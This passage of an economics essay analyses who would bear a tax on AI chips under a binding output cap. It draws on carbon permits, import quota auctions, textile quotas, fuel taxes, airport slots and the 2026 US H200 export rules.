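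Britain's charge is not a clean test of the one-for-one result. It covered only British generators, a small part of the emissions under the cap, so it would have lowered the permit price by much less than £18. The cap also stopped being fixed before Britain left the EU system at the end of 2020. (Britain kept the charge, but the government has now confirmed that it will end in April 2028, as Holder reports in *'It has done its job'*.)

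A 2018 reform changed the cap through a mechanism called the Market Stability Reserve. Perino and colleagues explain it in a digest for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce Emissions?* Companies can save unused permits for later years. When they have saved too many, the reserve cancels some, so nobody can ever use those permits to emit. If a national policy leaves ten more permits unused, for example, the reserve might cancel four.

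Perino and colleagues estimate the waterbed effect at 21 percent for 2020, meaning that a 100-tonne fall in demand for permits that year raised emissions elsewhere by 21 tonnes and cut the total by 79. Their estimate rises to 53 percent for 2025 and 100 percent after 2030, when the cap is in effect fixed again.

Their full formula also allows for what they call internal leakage. A country that taxes its own power stations may import more electricity from its neighbors, whose power stations then need more permits. Let L be the share of the domestic cut that this offsets before the permit price changes, and W the waterbed effect. Then

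fall in total emissions = fall in the country's emissions × (1 − L) × (1 − W)

If a country cuts emissions by 100 tonnes, a third of the cut leaks, and the waterbed effect is 50 percent, total emissions fall by about 33 tonnes. If the waterbed effect is 100 percent, total emissions do not fall at all, whatever the leakage.

As the European reserve shows, a binding cap keeps a tax on chips from raising their price only if the cap stays fixed when the tax is introduced. Suppose the regulator cuts the cap from 4 million to 3.5 million whenever a quota right is worth less than $20,000, because it takes a low value as a sign that the cap is too generous. A tax of $25,000 would reduce the value of a right to $15,000 and trigger the cut. Buyers would then pay $52,500 a chip, and a right would be worth $17,500. The tax would have raised the price by $2,500, or 10 percent of the tax, even though the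 cap was binding throughout.

A government could also adopt such a rule deliberately. If it wanted the tax to slow AI, it could lower the cap each time it raised the tax, but the slowdown would come from the lower cap.

### Measuring implicit tariffs in New Zealand

From 1981 to 1991 New Zealand auctioned the right to import goods in more than 400 categories, and any resident could bid. The government originally wanted to use the bids to work out the implicit tariff on each good, then replace the quotas with tariffs of the same size. It never set tariffs that way, but it tended to lift the quotas with the lowest bids first.

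*Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) estimates the implicit tariffs from the bids. In their model, a license is worth the home price minus both the world price and the importer's own cost of importing and distributing the good. This is the identity above without a tax, except that importers' costs differ. The implicit tariff is then roughly the value of a license to the importer who only just finds one worth having.

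Winners paid what they had bid. Under the model's assumptions, the average winning bid should be no higher than the implicit tariff. If bidders knew fairly well what a license would be worth to them, the average without the lowest winning bid should be no lower than the implicit tariff. In data from 219 auctions between 1987 and 1990, the two averages were 17.5 percent and 18.8 percent of the value of the imports, so if the assumptions hold, the implicit tariff lies within that narrow range.

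Importers could also resell their licenses. If resale prices measure what a license is worth, they should fall between the two averages. McAfee and colleagues tested this with records of 1,447 resales from an Auckland broker that dealt mainly in clothing licenses, adjusting the prices for the time between auction and resale. The prediction failed because, for the auctions with matching resales, the resale price averaged 33 percent while the upper limit averaged 26 percent.

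The failure was common across products. Of the ten kinds of clothing whose licenses were resold in every year, seven had resale prices significantly above the upper limit. Licenses for women's and girls' windjackets resold for less than the lower limit.

McAfee and colleagues consider several explanations. Bidders who wanted many licenses may have bid low on some to keep their total cost down, but the data show little consistent sign of this. Bidders may also have bid low for fear of overpaying for licenses whose resale value nobody knew yet. In a simple model, though, that fear produces a gap of more than 20 percent only with three or fewer bidders, and these auctions typically had dozens.

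McAfee and colleagues tentatively favor a third explanation, in which brokers bought licenses on speculation and then charged more than a competitive price when demand turned out to be high. If so, the resale prices are too high, and the auction prices may have been about right. But this doesn't explain why buyers paid brokers' prices when they could have bid at the next auction instead. They conclude that auction prices are a useful lower bound on the implicit tariff and that a reliable upper bound is hard to find.

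A lower bound on the implicit tariff would still be useful to a government taxing chips. Suppose quota rights sell for $12,000 at auction while the tax is $25,000. The implicit tariff is probably at least $37,000, and the government could raise the tax by up to $12,000 with some confidence that buyers would not bear the increase.

Krishna, Erzan and Tan tested the identity more directly using Hong Kong clothing. The United States limited clothing imports under an international system of quotas, and Hong Kong exporters traded the licenses they needed. The researchers added the license price, the American tariff and transport costs to the Hong Kong price. If everyone took prices as given, the sum should have matched the price in the United States. It did not, and they found evidence that American importers kept a substantial part of the rent.

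That result suggests that a tariff and the price of a license can add up to less than the full gap between price and cost. If large cloud companies were in a similar position and bought chips for less than the market would bear, the price of a quota right would understate the chips' scarcity.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

By 1978 Bhagwati considered the scope of the equivalence "strictly limited, almost negligible". The proof takes the supply and demand curves as given, but they may move for outside reasons while the tariff or quota stays the same, as demand does in Kreinin (1970), *More On The Equivalence Of Tariffs And Quotas*. The choice of policy may also move the curves, as it does under monopoly.

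The claim about chips requires less than full equivalence between tariffs and quotas. Bhagwati compared a market with a tariff to a market with a quota instead, while the chip claim compares a capped market with and without a tax. If demand grows, output can grow under a tax alone but not under a cap, so the two are no longer equivalent. But the price under the cap is still the same with or without the tax.

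Tariffs and quotas also have different effects when countries retaliate. Bhagwati cites work by Rodriguez and Tower on two countries that repeatedly respond to each other's trade barriers. With tariffs, one country may end up better off, or the tariffs may rise and fall in cycles, while with quotas, trade shrinks toward zero. This difference matters to a government choosing between a chip tariff and a chip quota, but not to one adding a tax to a cap that already covers the whole world.

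Larue (1995), in *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production, Smuggling, and the Non-Equivalence Between Tariffs and Quotas*, adds smuggling to Bhagwati's case of a monopoly in home production. People in the model smuggle when the home price is far enough above the world price. Tariffs and quotas both give people a reason to smuggle, as the chapter *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control* notes. But under a binding cap with tradable rights, a chip tax doesn't change the incentive to produce illegally. A company that hides a chip from the authorities saves the tax and the price of a right, which together come to $40,000 whatever the tax is.

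The tax is neutral except for a small effect on the timing of sales. Konieczny and Waschik (1999), in *The Nonequivalence of Tariffs and Quotas in a Dynamic Trade Model*, note that a seller with a quota for a given period would rather use it early and start earning interest on the profit. Prices are therefore lower at the start of the period than at the end. At an interest rate of 5 percent, waiting a year for a profit of $40,000 costs a seller $2,000 in interest, so the chip price would have to rise by about that much over the year to make waiting worthwhile. A tax of $25,000 would reduce the profit to $15,000, and a rise of $750 would be enough. The tax would make prices steadier within the year, but with the straight-line demand in the example it would not change their average.

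Differences among traders matter more for the choice between a tax and a quota. In Krishna and Tan (2007), *Trade Policy with Heterogeneous Traders*, importers pay a fixed cost to enter the market and only then learn how cheaply they can buy abroad. Both policies drive some importers out. Under a quota, the price of a license falls as they leave, which helps the rest stay, and imports remain at the quota. A tariff stays fixed, so imports end up lower than the government intended. Adding a tax to a quota should not cause this shortfall as long as importers buy their licenses in a competitive market, since license prices can fall to offset the tax.

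Krishna and Tan also find that whether importers pay for their licenses or get them for free makes a difference. How governments hand out quota rights can affect producers too. Some of the countries in Bhagwati's study gave manufacturers licenses for imported materials in proportion to their factory capacity, which gave them a reason to build more capacity even when they already had idle factories.

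A chip regulator could easily repeat this mistake by dividing the cap among companies according to plant size. With no tax, a company would be willing to spend up to $40,000 on useless capacity to get the right to make one more chip. A tax of $25,000 would reduce that to $15,000. Buyers would still pay $50,000 a chip, but the industry would waste less money on factories it was not allowed to use.

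## Who holds the scarcity rent

In the example so far, producers hold the quota rights and the tax comes out of their profits. A government could instead sell the rights, or give them to cloud companies or other countries. A producer that holds rights may still have to share the rent with a supplier or customer that has strong bargaining power. In most of these cases a chip still costs $50,000, but different people bear the tax.

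### Rights given to producers

If the regulator gives all 4 million rights to producers for free, the producers bear the whole tax, as before. If producers can trade the rights, the loss falls on whoever owns a right when the tax becomes known, as theory predicts for a tax on land.

The loss per right is much larger if rights last for many years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent right to make one chip a year is worth $800,000 if it earns $40,000 a year. A permanent tax that cuts those earnings to $15,000 a year lowers the right's value to $300,000.

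Companies also spend money to get free rights. Lake and Linask (2015), in *The Near-Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*, model companies that lobby for import licenses, where each company's share of the licenses equals its share of the lobbying. If there are n identical companies, then

total spending on lobbying = (n − 1)/n × total rent

In the chip example, five companies competing for $160 billion of rent would spend $128 billion on lobbying and have $32 billion left. With a tax of $25,000 per chip, they would compete for $60 billion, spend $48 billion and have $12 billion left. The treasury would collect $100 billion, but the companies would be only $20 billion worse off. The other $80 billion would come from lower lobbying spending, and in the model the people who did that lobbying move to productive work.

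That result holds only if the companies know about the tax before they lobby. If they have already spent the $128 billion, they lose the full $100 billion. They may also lobby for a share of the tax revenue. Lake and Linask get the same formula for this lobbying, so if the five companies lobbied as hard for the revenue as for the rights, total spending would return to $128 billion. Companies that deal with each other year after year may instead tacitly agree not to lobby, and then they bear the whole tax.

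Free rights can also go to high-cost producers. Suppose companies whose chips cost $40,000 each to make receive 1 million of the rights and may not sell them, while everyone else's chips cost $10,000. Without a tax, the high-cost producers earn $10,000 a chip. A tax of $25,000 raises their cost to $65,000, so they stop producing. Output falls to 3 million chips and the price rises to $55,000, even though the tax is well below the $40,000 a chip that the other producers earned before it.

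Boughner and colleagues describe the same problem with import quotas. If the rights go to high-cost exporters who cannot transfer them, a tariff leaves part of the quota unused. In the chip example, letting companies trade the rights would solve the problem. Lower-cost producers would buy them, output would stay at 4 million, and buyers would keep paying $50,000.

### Rights sold at auction

When many companies bid for rights and expect the same profit from them, competition should push the winning bid up to that profit. Antelo and Bru (2022), in *Optimal capacity allocation in a vertical industry*, make this assumption about a government that auctions production capacity. In the chip example, it gives these results:

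| | Winning bid per right | Tax per chip | Treasury receives per chip | Winner's profit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $40,000 | none | $40,000 | none |
| Tax announced before the auction | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | none |
| Surprise tax after the auction | $40,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 | loss of $25,000 |

If the government announces the tax before it auctions the quota, the tax mostly reduces its own auction revenue. It collects $100 billion in tax, but bidders pay $100 billion less at the auction.

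A surprise tax does raise money, and the companies that won the auction bear it. They still make all 4 million chips, because they cannot get their bids back and each chip brings in $15,000 more than it costs in production and tax. Buyers therefore still pay $50,000 per chip.

But the government cannot count on surprising bidders twice. If they see a 40 percent chance of a $25,000 tax, they will bid $30,000 per chip instead of the original $40,000. The treasury then receives $30,000 if the tax never comes and $55,000 if it does, an average of $40,000. Bidders who dislike risk will offer less than $30,000, so the possibility of a tax may cost the treasury more than the tax raises on average.

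Real auctions may not collect the whole rent, as New Zealand's import licenses suggest. Governments also seldom hold auctions. Lake and Linask note that governments most often hand out import licenses in response to companies' requests.

The tax matters more if one government collects it and another body sells the rights. If an international agency auctions the 4 million rights but a single country makes all the chips, and that country announces a $25,000 tax, the agency's income drops from $160 billion to $60 billion and the country gets the difference. An agreement that relied on auction revenue, perhaps to pay for inspections, would need to limit such taxes.

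### Purchase rights for cloud companies and countries

A regulator could also leave production alone and require buyers to hold a right for each chip they purchase. If it issues 4 million purchase rights and sellers compete, the sellers get none of the rent. They would be willing to make more chips at $10,000 each, so competition for the limited number of customers with rights pushes the invoice price down to $10,000. Each right is worth $40,000, and the full cost of getting a chip is still $50,000.

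A tax of $25,000 raises the invoice to $35,000 and lowers the value of the right to $15,000. A cloud company that received a million rights for free loses $25 billion a year. A company that has to buy its rights is no worse off, because it still pays $50,000 in total, with $35,000 for the chip and $15,000 for the right.

Buyers who received their rights for free bear the whole tax, which appears on their invoices as a higher price. They bear it as owners of scarce rights, but the cost of using one more chip has not changed. The same number of chips is in service, so if cloud companies compete for customers, they cannot charge more for computing power, and their shareholders bear the loss.

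The rights could go to countries instead. Suppose a country receives 500,000 purchase rights a year and auctions them to its own companies. It would raise $20 billion a year without the tax and $7.5 billion with it. If the country that makes the chips imposed the tax, that country would collect the $12.5 billion difference.

This result requires competition among sellers, because a monopoly seller could charge more than $10,000 and take some of the rights' value for itself, with or without a tax.

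### Foundries, designers and memory makers

The way the regulator writes the cap affects who gets the rent, because a right to make chips is worth little to a company that cannot get the parts. Foundries make processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many processors. If the cap limits wafers and foundries hold the rights, designers will bid up the price of wafers. If the cap limits finished chips and designers hold the rights, foundries have to compete for the designers' orders, at least where there is more than one good foundry.

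In Antelo and Bru's model, a supplier that is much better than its rivals can take part of the scarcity rent. Suppose designers hold the rights, and the best foundry can supply everything in a chip at a cost of $10,000, while its nearest rival needs $30,000. The best foundry can charge just under $30,000 without losing the order. If the designer then sells the chip for $50,000, each of them gets about $20,000 of the rent.

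A tax of $15,000 falls entirely on the designer. The rival foundry still charges $30,000, so the best foundry can too, and the designer's profit drops to $5,000. With a tax of $25,000, a designer who paid $30,000 for the chip would lose money, so the best foundry has to cut its price to $25,000 to keep the business. The tax then costs the designer $20,000 and the foundry $5,000, while buyers still pay $50,000, as they do under the smaller tax.

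How the designer and the foundry share the tax depends on the designer's alternatives, not on which company sends in the money. If there were no rival foundry and the two companies split the rent equally, a tax of $25,000 would cost each of them $12,500.

Large designers may get better terms. Antelo and Bru show that a big enough company can respond to a high input price by making fewer units and charging more for each, which would reduce the supplier's sales. Small companies can't make that threat because they would use their full quota anyway. Companies bid more for rights that come with this advantage, and Antelo and Bru find that a government can sometimes earn more by selling most of the capacity to one firm, without necessarily raising consumer prices.

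### Where the rent sits in 2026

No legal cap exists yet, but the shortage is severe, and memory makers seem to be gaining the most from it. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 80 percent of revenue for the third quarter. TSMC's figure for the same quarter was 58.7 percent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter implies about 63 percent, based on the numbers in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

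These margins do not measure scarcity rent, because they cover everything the companies sell and include the return on past research and any profit from weak competition. Recent changes in prices and margins are slightly better evidence, and they suggest that some of the rent is moving from Nvidia to its suppliers. SK hynix's selling prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose by a percentage in the high twenties in the quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent because its components cost more.

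Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers also rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company would put "suppliers first", according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

A legal cap could move the rent from memory makers to whoever holds the quota rights. Suppose there is no cap, but the world has only enough memory for 5 million chips. The price of a chip is then $45,000, and memory makers can collect the $35,000 above cost. If a law then limits output to 4 million chips, there is more memory than anyone needs, so its makers compete and its price falls to cost. The price of a chip rises to $50,000, and the quota holders collect the full $40,000 above cost. A tax would fall on them,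 even if memory makers had been earning most of the rent a year earlier. In practice, contracts like Nvidia's would delay the change, because the company would still owe money for memory it was no longer allowed to put into chips.

A tax also affects later supply differently for the two kinds of rent. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and plans to add capacity. Taxing the profits from that capacity could prolong the shortage and leave buyers paying more. Under a fixed legal cap, the tax would not have this effect, because new factories could not increase the number of chips.

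What companies save on also depends on what is limited. Some customers are switching from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use. SK hynix's managers said this lets them build more AI processors from a limited supply of memory, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a report on the company's earnings call. A cap on the number of chips would have the opposite effect, encouraging companies to make each chip better.

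### Prices below the clearing level

When sellers charge less than the market-clearing price, the customers they choose to serve hold part of the rent. Suppose that under the 4 million cap, chips list for $35,000 and buyers want 7 million at that price. A customer who gets a chip for $35,000 could resell it for $50,000 if the seller allowed it, so the customer holds $15,000 of the rent and the seller holds $25,000.

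If the government then adds a tax of $10,000 per chip, the seller can raise the list price to $45,000 without losing a sale, because buyers still want 5 million chips at that price. The seller still keeps $25,000 per chip, but the favored customer's share drops to $5,000. The customer therefore bears the whole tax, even though the cap was binding throughout and the resale price did not change.

If customers cannot resell chips, buyers as a group may lose less than the tax raises. Suppose the seller picks customers at random from everyone willing to pay the list price. At $35,000, some chips go to companies that value them at barely that much. When the price rises to $45,000, those companies drop out, and others that value the chips more take their place. The treasury collects $40 billion, but consumer surplus falls by only $20 billion, from $70 billion to $50 billion.

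The seller might also keep the list price unchanged. It could have charged $45,000 before the tax and chose not to, perhaps to keep important customers from designing their own chips. If that reason still applies, the seller will pay some or all of the tax itself. But the tax also gives it an excuse to raise the price, and customers may resent an increase less if they can see where the money goes.

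Nvidia's recent behavior fits this picture fairly well. Kress said in November 2026 that demand exceeded supply, yet the company was absorbing higher costs to honor prices already agreed with customers. It plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027, partly to recover those costs. Nvidia might handle a new chip tax the same way, paying it on existing orders and charging customers more on later ones. But higher prices next year would not prove that today's are too low, because demand is growing and a company with market power can pass on costs even when it has been charging the most profitable price.

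Memory makers also ration their output. SK hynix has supply agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028. Each agreement keeps the price within a negotiated range. If the market price rises above that range, the customer holds the difference as rent, and a supplier that owes a new tax may be able to recover it only until the contract price reaches the top of the range.

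SK hynix's managers also said that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as the company could supply, 董 reports. In the chip example, buyers would want twice the capped quantity at a price of $30,000, which is $20,000 below the clearing price. But SK hynix's figure may overstate the shortage. Customers who expect to get only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they need, and a company talking to investors has reason to repeat the number.

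### Who kept the rent on Hong Kong's clothing

The best evidence on whether quota holders keep the whole rent comes from Hong Kong's clothing exports to the United States under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, an international quota system. Economists who estimated the cost of these quotas usually assumed that the markets for clothing and licenses were competitive and that the exporting country received all the rent.

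Krishna, Erzan and Tan tested that assumption in *Rent Sharing in the Multi‐Fibre Arrangement* (1994). Suppose a shirt costs $6 in Hong Kong, the license costs $2, and the tariff and transport cost $1 each. If the assumption were right, the shirt would sell for $10 in the United States. If it sells for $12, someone on the American side is keeping $2 of the rent.

A simple comparison of average prices could mislead, because American-made clothing may be better than Hong Kong's, and a category such as "shirts" mixes cheap and expensive items. American importers still seemed to be keeping a substantial part of the rent after corrections for both problems.

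Some errors could remain in either direction. If the corrections missed part of the difference in quality, part of the gap would look like rent but would be payment for better clothes. A license may also be worth more than the rent on one shipment. For example, exporters who use their licenses fully may receive more the next year, and will pay extra for that. This would raise the calculated total and hide some of the rent that importers kept.

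Bargaining power is a plausible explanation, since a few large American buyers may have been dealing with many small exporters. If the largest cloud companies could likewise keep the price of a chip at $35,000 when the market would clear at $50,000, the right to make one would sell for only $25,000. A tax could then fall partly on the cloud companies.

Boughner and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Hornig, Boisvert and Blandford of US cheese imports, for which both exporters and importers needed rights. Exporters took the larger share of the rent, but when the total rent grew, they seemed to care mainly about protecting their usual margin, and the importers' share rose toward half. If chip makers bargained the same way, a tax that shrank the rent would come largely out of their customers' share.

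## Telling a binding cap from a slack one

If the law capped chip output at 14 million a year instead of 4 million, producers in the example would make 12 million, the same as without a cap. A regulator could fine any company that exceeded its share of the cap, but no company would want to exceed it. Permission to make one more chip would add nothing to any company's profit, so the shadow value of the cap would be zero.

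A tax of $10,000 per chip then has the same effect as it would without a cap. Sellers need $20,000 to cover manufacture and tax, so the price rises from $10,000 to $20,000 and output falls from 12 million to 10 million. Consumer surplus drops from $360 billion a year to $250 billion. Buyers lose the $100 billion that the treasury collects and another $10 billion in value from chips they no longer buy, whereas the same tax would have cost them nothing under the cap of 4 million.

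A cap is binding if its shadow value is positive and slack if its shadow value is zero. A cap of exactly 12 million is therefore slack, even though producers make every chip it allows, and a tax of $10,000 would again double the price. A cap of 11.9 million barely binds. The price would be $10,500 and the scarcity rent $500, so any tax above $500 would make the cap slack.

A cap can also start to bind without any change in the law. Suppose every buyer becomes willing to pay $20,000 more for a chip, so that demand is P = 90 − 5Q. Producers would make 16 million chips without a cap, so the cap of 14 million binds. The price is $20,000 and the scarcity rent is $10,000. A tax of $10,000 takes all the rent and leaves the price at $20,000.

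With the tax in place, buyers pay $20,000 both before and after demand grows. In both cases, half of the price goes to the treasury and the other half just covers the cost of production. But if the tax were repealed, the price would halve in the first case and stay the same in the second. Someone who saw only prices and costs could not tell the two cases apart, but they could from output, which is 10 million before demand grows and 14 million after.

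### Signs of a binding cap

Output is therefore the first thing to check. If producers consistently make far fewer chips than the cap allows, the cap is probably slack. One exception is when the regulator has given rights to companies that can't use them and aren't allowed to sell them. Output at the limit is weaker evidence, since a cap of 12 million would also look fully used.

If companies can trade quota rights, the price of a right is better evidence of whether the cap binds. A company will pay $15,000 for permission to make a chip only if the permission is worth about that much. But if companies can save unused rights, as they can with European carbon permits, a right may have a positive price even in a year when the cap is slack, because buyers expect the cap to bind later.

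A price well above marginal cost is a third sign of a binding cap, but only if competition would normally have closed the gap. Nvidia earned large margins on its chips with no legal cap on output. A monopolist can also keep its price above marginal cost by producing less than the cap allows, which leaves the cap slack. The gap points to a binding cap when several sellers would make more chips at the current price but the law stops them.

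Regulators could also watch what happens to prices when production costs change. If memory becomes $2,000 cheaper per chip and the cap is slack, competition will lower the chip's price by $2,000. If the cap binds, the price will stay the same and sellers will keep the savings. A tax is another cost, so a government could learn a good deal about who would bear it from earlier cost changes.

### Diesel and gasoline when refineries are full

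Marion and Muehlegger (2011), in *Fuel Tax Incidence and Supply Conditions*, tested whether sellers bear more of a fuel tax when refineries are running near capacity, as they should if refineries at capacity act like a binding cap. The Cato Institute quotes their finding on gasoline taxes, but they also studied diesel.

They collected monthly retail prices and tax rates from 1983 to 2003, for gasoline in all 50 states and for diesel in 22. They then compared each month's change in a state's fuel price with the change in its tax, after removing the effect of anything that changed prices nationwide that month, such as the cost of crude oil. Slow trends in a state's economy can't distort this comparison much, but another local change in the same month could.

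On average, buyers paid the whole tax. A one-cent tax increase raised the price of diesel by 1.09 cents and gasoline by 1.05 cents, and neither figure is statistically different from one cent. Marion and Muehlegger then split the months by how much of the country's refining capacity was in use, which they could do from 1990 on.

| Refining capacity in use | Diesel pass-through | Gasoline pass-through |
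|---|---|---|
| Below 85 percent | 129 percent | 104 percent |
| 85 to 90 percent | 100 percent | 101 percent |
| 90 to 95 percent | 106 percent | 121 percent |
| Above 95 percent | 41 percent | 90 percent |

As predicted, the pass-through of diesel taxes is close to or above 100 percent until refineries are nearly full, and then it falls by more than half. In the later journal version of their paper, Marion and Muehlegger estimate that buyers paid about half of the tax in the busiest months. We would expect a capacity limit to cause such a sudden drop, since a refinery can still raise its output at 88 percent of capacity but not at 99 percent.

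The diesel result depends on few tax changes, however. Refinery use exceeded 95 percent in only 36 months, and states raised their diesel tax in about 1 percent of their months in that group, or roughly eight times. The margin of error is therefore wide, from about 12 to 71 percent. That range excludes both full pass-through and the zero pass-through that theory predicts under a strict cap.

A state tax should fall mostly on buyers even when the country's refineries are full, because suppliers can sell in other states instead. The gasoline result fits this prediction, so diesel is the exception. Perhaps suppliers could not redirect much diesel within a month because pipelines and storage terminals were also full, but Marion and Muehlegger did not test that explanation.

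Their own explanation for gasoline is that refineries run near capacity mostly in spring and summer, when Americans drive most and may be less willing to cut back if the price rises. Demand for diesel doesn't seem to push refineries near capacity, so the diesel estimate is a cleaner test of what happens when supply tightens.

The elasticity formula shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose the supply elasticity is normally 2 and the demand elasticity 0.2, so buyers pay 2/2.2, or 91 percent, of a tax. If full refineries cut the supply elasticity to 0.2 and the demand elasticity stays at 0.2, the buyers' share falls to 50 percent. If the demand elasticity also falls by nine tenths, to 0.02, the buyers' share returns to 91 percent.

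This can't happen under a strict legal cap, which makes the supply elasticity exactly zero. The gasoline result applies more to physical shortages, where supply can still respond a little, than to quotas. TSMC's plants resemble the refineries. They are nearly full and demand is strong, but a tax on chips today could well raise prices.

Fuel blends provide another test. Clean air rules require some American cities to use special gasoline blends, and a state with several blends has a more complicated supply chain that adjusts less easily. Regulators decide which blends a state needs, so this constraint doesn't come from high demand. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that pass-through of the gasoline tax is 22 percentage points lower in a state that uses two blends equally than in a state that uses one. This supports their explanation, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could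 be due to chance.

Low inventories had the opposite effect from full refineries. In the 10 percent of months when wholesalers had the least diesel in storage, buyers paid 159 percent of a tax increase. Pass-through above 100 percent can't occur in a competitive market, so Marion and Muehlegger suspect that companies with fuel to sell had gained market power over those without. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that sellers bear a tax.

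Storage can also make a price jump misleading. If everyone knows that a tax will start next month, sellers with fuel in storage will sell more now. That lowers the price this month and raises it next month, until selling in either month earns the same after tax. The price then jumps by the whole tax when it takes effect, even if refineries can't change their output. Chips are easy to store too, so a government that announced a chip tax months ahead might see a similar jump under a binding cap. To find out who bore the tax, it would have to compare prices over a longer period.

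### Airport slots and flight taxes

Airports are closer to the capped chip market because many have a legal limit on flights. At a crowded airport, an airline needs a quota right, called a slot, to land or take off at a certain time. Airlines sometimes sell their slots. In early 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid Air France-KLM $75 million for one pair of slots at London's Heathrow, according to ACI EUROPE's *How Airport Capacity Impacts Air Fares*.

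At a discount rate of 5 percent, that pair is worth $3.75 million a year. If it allows one landing and one takeoff a day with 250 passengers each, the airline expected revenue per passenger to exceed its other costs by about $20. Such a price is strong evidence that the limit binds, at least at the hours those slots cover. Most large airports are full only at some hours, so a slot for an unpopular hour may be worth nothing. Airlines don't have to disclose what they pay, so outsiders see few such prices.

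Air fares are easier to observe. SEO Amsterdam Economics' *The impact of airport capacity constraints on air fares* (2017), written with researchers at Cranfield University, analyzed about 65,000 fares on routes to and from European airports. After allowing for other influences on fares, it found that flights cost more at airports that use more of their capacity. It estimated the total premium at €2.1 billion a year and projected that it would reach €6.3 billion by 2035.

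ACI EUROPE, which represents European airports, commissioned the study and uses it to argue that airlines earning scarcity rent don't pass on changes in their costs, so higher airport charges would not raise fares. This is the same argument as the one about chips. Airports have an interest in making it, because European regulators hold down airport charges partly to protect passengers.

The study supports this conclusion only indirectly. It shows that fares rise with congestion, which suggests that airlines earn rent, but it did not track fares before and after a change in charges. Adding airport charges to the model for a smaller set of flights did not remove the congestion premium. The study also found that taxes and charges per passenger were higher at congested airports on intercontinental flights, but barely higher on flights within Europe. ACI EUROPE treats this as inconclusive evidence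 that governments already collect some of the rent.

*Aviation taxes and charges*, a review of existing research by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, concludes instead that airlines probably pass on most of a tax increase. They tend to pass on more to business travelers and others who care less about price, and on routes with little competition.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An airline at an airport with free slots has no scarcity rent, so it should pass on a tax, and research covering airports of all kinds will mostly find that airlines do. An earlier CE Delft study, written for the Dutch finance ministry, covers airports with and without free slots. In *Effecten van een verhoging van de vliegbelasting*, Grebe and Meijer (2022) modeled a planned increase in the tax on passengers departing from Dutch airports, from €8.38 to €26.33.

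At a small airport where the limit on flights binds, a higher tax is expected to come first out of the extra profits airlines earn because flights are scarce. Passenger numbers would fall only if the tax were larger than those profits.

Schiphol, the main Dutch airport, is more complicated because passengers changing planes there don't pay the tax. If Schiphol has room to spare, the tax discourages local passengers, airlines cut some flights, and connecting passengers have fewer flights to choose from. If Schiphol is full, the seats that local passengers give up become available to connecting passengers at lower fares. In the model's results for 2024, the number of connecting passengers falls by 2.7 percent if the limit doesn't bind and rises by 5.9 percent if it does.

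The government could not have known in advance which of those results to expect. The modelers used two rates of economic growth and two limits for Schiphol, 440,000 and 500,000 flights a year. With fast growth, demand exceeds the lower limit throughout the period but doesn't reach the higher one until around 2026. A government setting a chip cap would face the same difficulty, since whether the cap binds in three years depends on how much demand for AI grows.

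The study's estimates of ticket prices are less useful here because Grebe and Meijer assume that airlines add the whole €17.95 increase to the fare, which makes an average round trip to London about 12 percent more expensive. They note that at a full airport, the scarcity part of the fare would shrink and offset some of this. Their percentages therefore apply to an airport with spare capacity and aren't evidence that airlines pass on taxes when slots are scarce.

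The size of the rent may matter more than whether the limit binds. In results ACI EUROPE published, a typical one-way fare was about €145 at a fairly empty airport and €150 at one as busy as Schiphol was in 2014. If the €5 difference is all scarcity rent, the rent is about €10 on a round trip. A tax increase of €17.95 would exceed that, so airlines would have to raise fares or cut flights. At an airport as busy as Heathrow, the premium was about €12 each way, or €24 on a round trip, so the same tax could have come out of rent. These figures are averages across all hours of the day, from a model whose designers did not trust it to measure the total premium, so they indicate only the rough scale of the rent.

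Fares might also rise at a full airport because slots limit the number of flights, while the tax applies to passengers. An airline that owes more per passenger can keep all its slots and use smaller planes, or replace some economy seats with a business cabin. Fewer people then fly, at higher fares. The same could happen with chips if the regulator capped silicon wafers and the government taxed each chip, because companies could make fewer, larger chips from each wafer.

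### The American limits on H200 exports

The closest thing to a chip tax under a chip cap in 2026 is the American policy on Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-line AI chip. The United States used to reject applications to sell such chips to China by default. In January the Commerce Department switched to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to certify that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

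The exports also must not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave for China.

The testing requirement makes the tax possible. Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) set a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips the day before the rule took effect. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and most other domestic uses. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing, as The Korea Herald reported. The importer can't claim the money back when the chips leave.

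This arrangement replaced a simpler plan for the government to take a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales. Lawyers had questioned whether that plan would violate the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Covington & Burling's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that foreign-made chips would presumably have to pay the import tariff before qualifying for the more favorable review. Economically, the tariff is an ad valorem tax on H200s for China.

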